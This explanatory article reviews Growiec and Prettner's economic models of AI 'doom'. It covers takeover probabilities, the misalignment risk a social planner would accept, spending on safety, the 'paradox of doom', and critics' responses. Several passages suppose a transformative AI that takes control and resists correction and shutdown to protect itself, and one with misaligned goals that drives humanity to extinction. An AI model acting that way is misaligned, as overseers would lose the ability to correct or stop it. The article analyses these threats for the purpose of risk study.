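TAI arrives with probability $p_1$. It takes over with probability $p_2$, which means that it makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. With probability $p_3$ its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing from the start, which AI researchers call misalignment. If it starts out aligned, there is still a probability $p_4$ that nobody can correct its goals when a flaw shows up later. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so

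$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If all four probabilities are 0.5, immediate misalignment contributes 12.5 per cent and later failure 6.25 per cent, for a total of about 19 per cent. That leaves a 50 per cent chance that TAI never arrives, a 25 per cent chance that it arrives and people stay in control, and about a 6 per cent chance of "cornucopia", in which an aligned and correctable TAI runs a booming economy for human benefit.

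A TAI could cause extinction without being hostile. One with goals other than human welfare will use energy and materials that people need to live. If it maximises a measure of consumption that omits breathable air, it has no reason to keep the air breathable. Later failures can be slower. Rapid growth might release a pollutant whose dangers appear only after decades, and a TAI with fixed goals would resist any attempt to change course. The TAI might also stop working after people have lost the ability to run the economy without it.

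Even an aligned TAI would need a rule for whose well-being to maximise, and how. If it maximised total well-being, it might aim for a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living, while maximising the average would give it a reason to keep the population small. Many people could therefore fare badly even if the TAI achieved its goal.

Growiec and Prettner do not forecast p(doom). The published guesses they collect range from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 per cent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will cause extinction. They choose values of $p_1$ to $p_4$ that reproduce such guesses, but only as illustrations. Near the end, however, they come close to a forecast when they write that TAI without guaranteed alignment would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to "mere decades", although none of their calculations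 shows this.

### Why growth needs a takeover

Production in their model needs both physical action and information processing, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. As long as people do some essential part of the thinking, including decisions by managers, politicians and generals, their number and speed limit the whole economy. Once software makes these decisions too, output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots, as in Prettner's 2019 model. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect explosive growth only after an AI takeover, and they expect competition to push firms and armies towards a takeover because those that wait for human approval fall behind.

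The argument is plausible for full automation, but it may overstate how stark the choice is. Growiec and Prettner compare a takeover with growth at the historical rate of 1.75 per cent a year, although they expect TAI under human control to bring faster growth. A safe option with faster growth would make the gamble less attractive.

### What a social planner would accept

In the central comparison, a social planner who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year chooses between safe growth of 1.75 per cent and a takeover. The takeover brings growth of 30 per cent if the TAI is aligned and kills everyone at once if it is not. The highest probability of misalignment the planner will accept depends mostly on relative risk aversion, $\theta$.

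This number measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if $\theta$ is 1, about 35 per cent as much if it is 1.5, and a quarter as much if it is 2. When $\theta$ is 1, well-being in any year is the logarithm of consumption, and the discounted total is

$$W = \frac{\ln C_0}{\rho} + \frac{g}{\rho^2}$$

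where $C_0$ is today's consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, $\rho$ is the discount rate and $g$ is the growth rate. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a $C_0$ of 47,000. The safe path is then worth 359 + 19 = 378, and cornucopia 359 + 333 = 692. Extinction is worth nothing, so the planner needs at least a 378/692 chance of cornucopia, or 55 per cent. A 45 per cent chance that everyone dies is acceptable.

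At a $\theta$ of 1.5 the acceptable chance is 0.28 per cent, and at 2 it is about 0.001 per cent. (One sentence in the April 2026 text has 0.0028 per cent for the middle case, but this is a slip: the table beside it gives a probability of 0.0028, and the later discussion has 0.28 per cent.)

The collapse happens because well-being has an upper limit only when $\theta$ is above 1. With a $\theta$ of 1.5, yearly well-being cannot rise above 2, however much people consume. At a $C_0$ of 47,000 it is already 1.99, so cornucopia can add only about 0.01, while extinction takes away all of it. With a $\theta$ of 0.7, the model gives cornucopia infinite value and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, which is a good reason to distrust the model when $\theta$ is this low.

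Growiec and Prettner regard values above 1 as realistic because most estimates for individuals lie there. But those estimates come from choices about money and saving, while here the number has to describe attitudes to extinction, which they admit is uncharted territory. They also note that the few politicians and company heads who would make the decision may be much less cautious than most people.

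All these limits apply to the risk of disaster once a takeover has happened, not to p(doom) as a whole. Someone who gives every step a probability of 0.5 has a p(doom) of 19 per cent but expects disaster in 75 per cent of takeovers. The 75 per cent is the figure to compare with the planner's limit.

If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would still choose TAI provided that humanity had at least 42 years left with a $\theta$ of 1, or 196 years with a $\theta$ of 1.5. A more patient planner would require more time before certain extinction but, with a $\theta$ of 1, would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because the benefits would last so long. If the yearly risk keeps rising as consumption grows, a planner with a $\theta$ of 1.5 never chooses TAI.

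### The price of a year of life

The figure of 47,000 matters a great deal. It looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. A more sensible subsistence level of $1,000 would make today's consumption 47 times subsistence. The same formulas then give very different limits:

| θ | Acceptable risk, $C_0$ = 47,000 | Acceptable risk, $C_0$ = 47 |
|---|---|---|
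| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

One way to choose between the columns is to compare the values of life they imply. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. With a $\theta$ of 1.5 and a $C_0$ of 47,000, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $20 million, which is twice the official value of a whole life. With a $C_0$ of 47, it is worth about 12 years of consumption, or $550,000, which is still generous. So 0.28 per cent is far too strict by the usual standards of economics, and something like 9 per cent is easier to defend.

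This weakens the conclusion that TAI must be almost completely safe but does not reverse the advice. Growiec and Prettner report that leaders of AI companies have mentioned a p(doom) of about 10 to 25 per cent. The risk after a takeover cannot be lower than that, so anyone who believes these estimates and has a $\theta$ of 1.5 should still refuse.

Charles Jones, who also developed the Empty Planet model, found a similar pattern in work that began before theirs. He treats the danger as a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. In his November slides, Jones (2025) reports that society would accept a 33 per cent risk if $\theta$ is 1, but 2 per cent or less if $\theta$ is 2 or 3. The accepted risk is lower at these higher values because people who already live well gain more from extra years of life than from extra goods.

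Jones then finds that if AI also cured cancer and heart disease and halved mortality, even a society with a $\theta$ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills them. Growiec and Prettner reply that other extinction risks, such as asteroids, are tiny compared with the risk from AI, so AI could do little good by reducing them. This does not answer Jones, because the benefit in his argument is fewer individual deaths, which are common. They disagree about whether the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Taking a large risk for the sake of a cure can make sense to someone who thinks it is no worse, but is much harder to justify for someone who cares about later generations.

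### What it is worth paying to remove the risk

In the later part of the p(doom) paper, Growiec and Prettner suppose that nobody can stop TAI, and ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to make cornucopia certain. They set $\theta$ to 1, which gives the lowest answers in the range they consider realistic. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, and 92 per cent to avoid certain extinction after 100 years. They convert the 92 per cent figure to 64 per cent of US GDP, or $17.3 trillion a year.

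These numbers are less sensitive to the subsistence level. With a $C_0$ of 47, the 87.5 per cent falls only to 75. But the numbers are shares of consumption in an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year. In such an economy, someone who gives up seven eighths of their consumption is always about seven years behind where they would have been. After the first decade, that is a much smaller sacrifice than it sounds. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much of today's GDP to spend on safety.

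Growiec and Prettner also claim that even LeCun's very low estimate would justify paying at least 10 per cent of consumption. Their calculation assumes a 1 per cent chance of misalignment and a 1 per cent chance of later failure, or a total risk of about 2 per cent after a takeover. But in their own illustration of LeCun's view, TAI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and then a 1 per cent chance of taking over, which makes p(doom) about 0.01 per cent. That is 200 times smaller than the risk in the calculation, so somebody who agrees with LeCun has no reason to pay that much today.

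Jones's approach to spending is easier to apply. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In the published version, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

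Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. That figure is old, but it is far below 1 per cent of world GDP, which is more than $1 trillion. Even their lower numbers would justify spending much more, provided there are projects that would reduce the risk.

### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest that societies spend so little to reduce extinction risk partly because of the risk itself. As in Prettner's 2012 ageing paper, the risk of death adds to the discount rate. People who care only about themselves treat their own death and human extinction alike, since either would end their consumption. For people who also care about their descendants, having children is a hedge against their own death, because the children can still enjoy what they saved, but not against extinction,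 which would kill the children too.

In a population of constant size that values all generations equally, the risk of individual death drops out of the discount rate altogether. If there is no other reason for impatience, well-being $t$ years from now has the weight

$$(1-M)^t$$

where $M$ is the yearly risk of extinction. If people come to believe that this risk is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the weight of a benefit 100 years away falls from 0.90 to 0.37. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which a child counts for only about half because it carries half of each parent's genes. Children are then a partial hedge against death, and still none against extinction.

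The paradox is that a greater danger makes people care less about the future, and so invest less in preventing the danger. This argument is convincing for investments that leave the risk unchanged, such as a railway that takes a century to pay for itself, but spending on safety is different because it changes $M$.

Suppose that well-being stays constant and people discount it by 3 per cent a year on top of the annual extinction risk, $M$. The whole future is then worth about $1/(0.03+M)$ years of present well-being, which is 25 years when $M$ is 1 per cent and 32 when it is 0.1 per cent. Removing the risk completely raises both to 33, a gain of about 8 years where the risk is high and 1 year where it is low. Permanently removing a tenth of the risk is also worth more where the risk is high, by a factor of about six. So in these cases a higher risk strengthens the incentive to reduce it.

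The paradox does hold under other assumptions. If extinction is the only reason to discount, the future is worth $1/M$ years, and removing a tenth of the risk adds 11 years when $M$ is 1 per cent but 111 years when it is 0.1 per cent. The paradox can also hold for a programme that takes a fixed amount off the yearly risk, because a future that remains very dangerous is worth less to protect. Safety work that brings benefits only after fifty years also loses value if humanity may not last that long. The chance of surviving until then is 95 per cent when the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and 61 per cent when it is 1 per cent.

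Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for a measure that people believe will lower the risk. But every safety measure is meant to lower the risk, so the exception covers much of what the title is about. Their own p(doom) paper supports this, since its planner pays more to remove a larger risk. Doubt about whether safety measures work probably explains low spending better than impatience does.

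### Reviewers and sceptics

By Growiec's account, journals rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* seven times without sending it to referees, and then once more after two critical reports. *Economic Modelling* published it in 2026, in volume 163. Prettner is guest editor of an issue of that journal, but in the paper he and Growiec thank a different editor, Angus Chu, and two anonymous reviewers. Their April 2025 working paper called current safety efforts "vastly insufficient", and the 2026 abstract drops "vastly".

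The referees who rejected the paper objected that its probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity dies out after losing control of a superhuman AI, and that the argument does not depend on any particular probability. This is a good defence of the acceptable limits, which follow from preferences and growth rates, but a weaker defence of the advice, because whether to build TAI depends on whether the actual risk is above the limit. A limit of 0.28 per cent is so low that almost any worry about extinction is enough to justify not building it, but at a limit of 9 per cent the decision depends on how large the risk is.

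They also thought the assumption that humans could never reverse a takeover was too absolute. Growiec answered with a joke about film heroes who save the world. The paper's more serious answer is that a TAI would protect itself against being switched off and that its lead over humans would keep growing. Still, the assumption could easily be relaxed. If people regained control in half of the bad cases before anyone died, the acceptable chance of misalignment would roughly double.

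Other economists doubt that AI will bring either extinction or explosive growth. Growiec and Prettner place Daron Acemoglu and William Nordhaus in their "more of the same" scenario, in which TAI does not arrive. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Nordhaus found few signs in economic data that growth was about to take off. Growiec and Prettner reply that estimates like Acemoglu's are based on AI taking over one task after another, an assumption that no longer holds once AI does research or outperforms people at all mental work. If the sceptics are right, $p_1$ is low and there is little to decide, but they have not shown that the gamble would be worth taking if TAI did arrive.

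The paper has also drawn attention outside economics departments. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh used it to compare TAI with a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing under everyone on it. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, the pro-growth commentator James Pethokoukis took the paper as evidence that some people who worry about AI want to end its development. His reading goes further than the paper's recommendation to spend more on safety. It is closer to the paper's central result, but only for AI capable of taking over.

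Growiec speaks publicly about these risks far more than Prettner does. Growiec's web page *AI Doom* lists ten media appearances between July 2024 and November 2026, along with articles such as "The Apocalypse is Near", and mentions Prettner only as co-author of the two papers. Before they published together, Growiec predicted in *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) that TAI would most likely arrive within one to four decades. As a co-author, Prettner has backed the call for more safety research and the limits on acceptable risk, but he has not given a p(doom) of his own.
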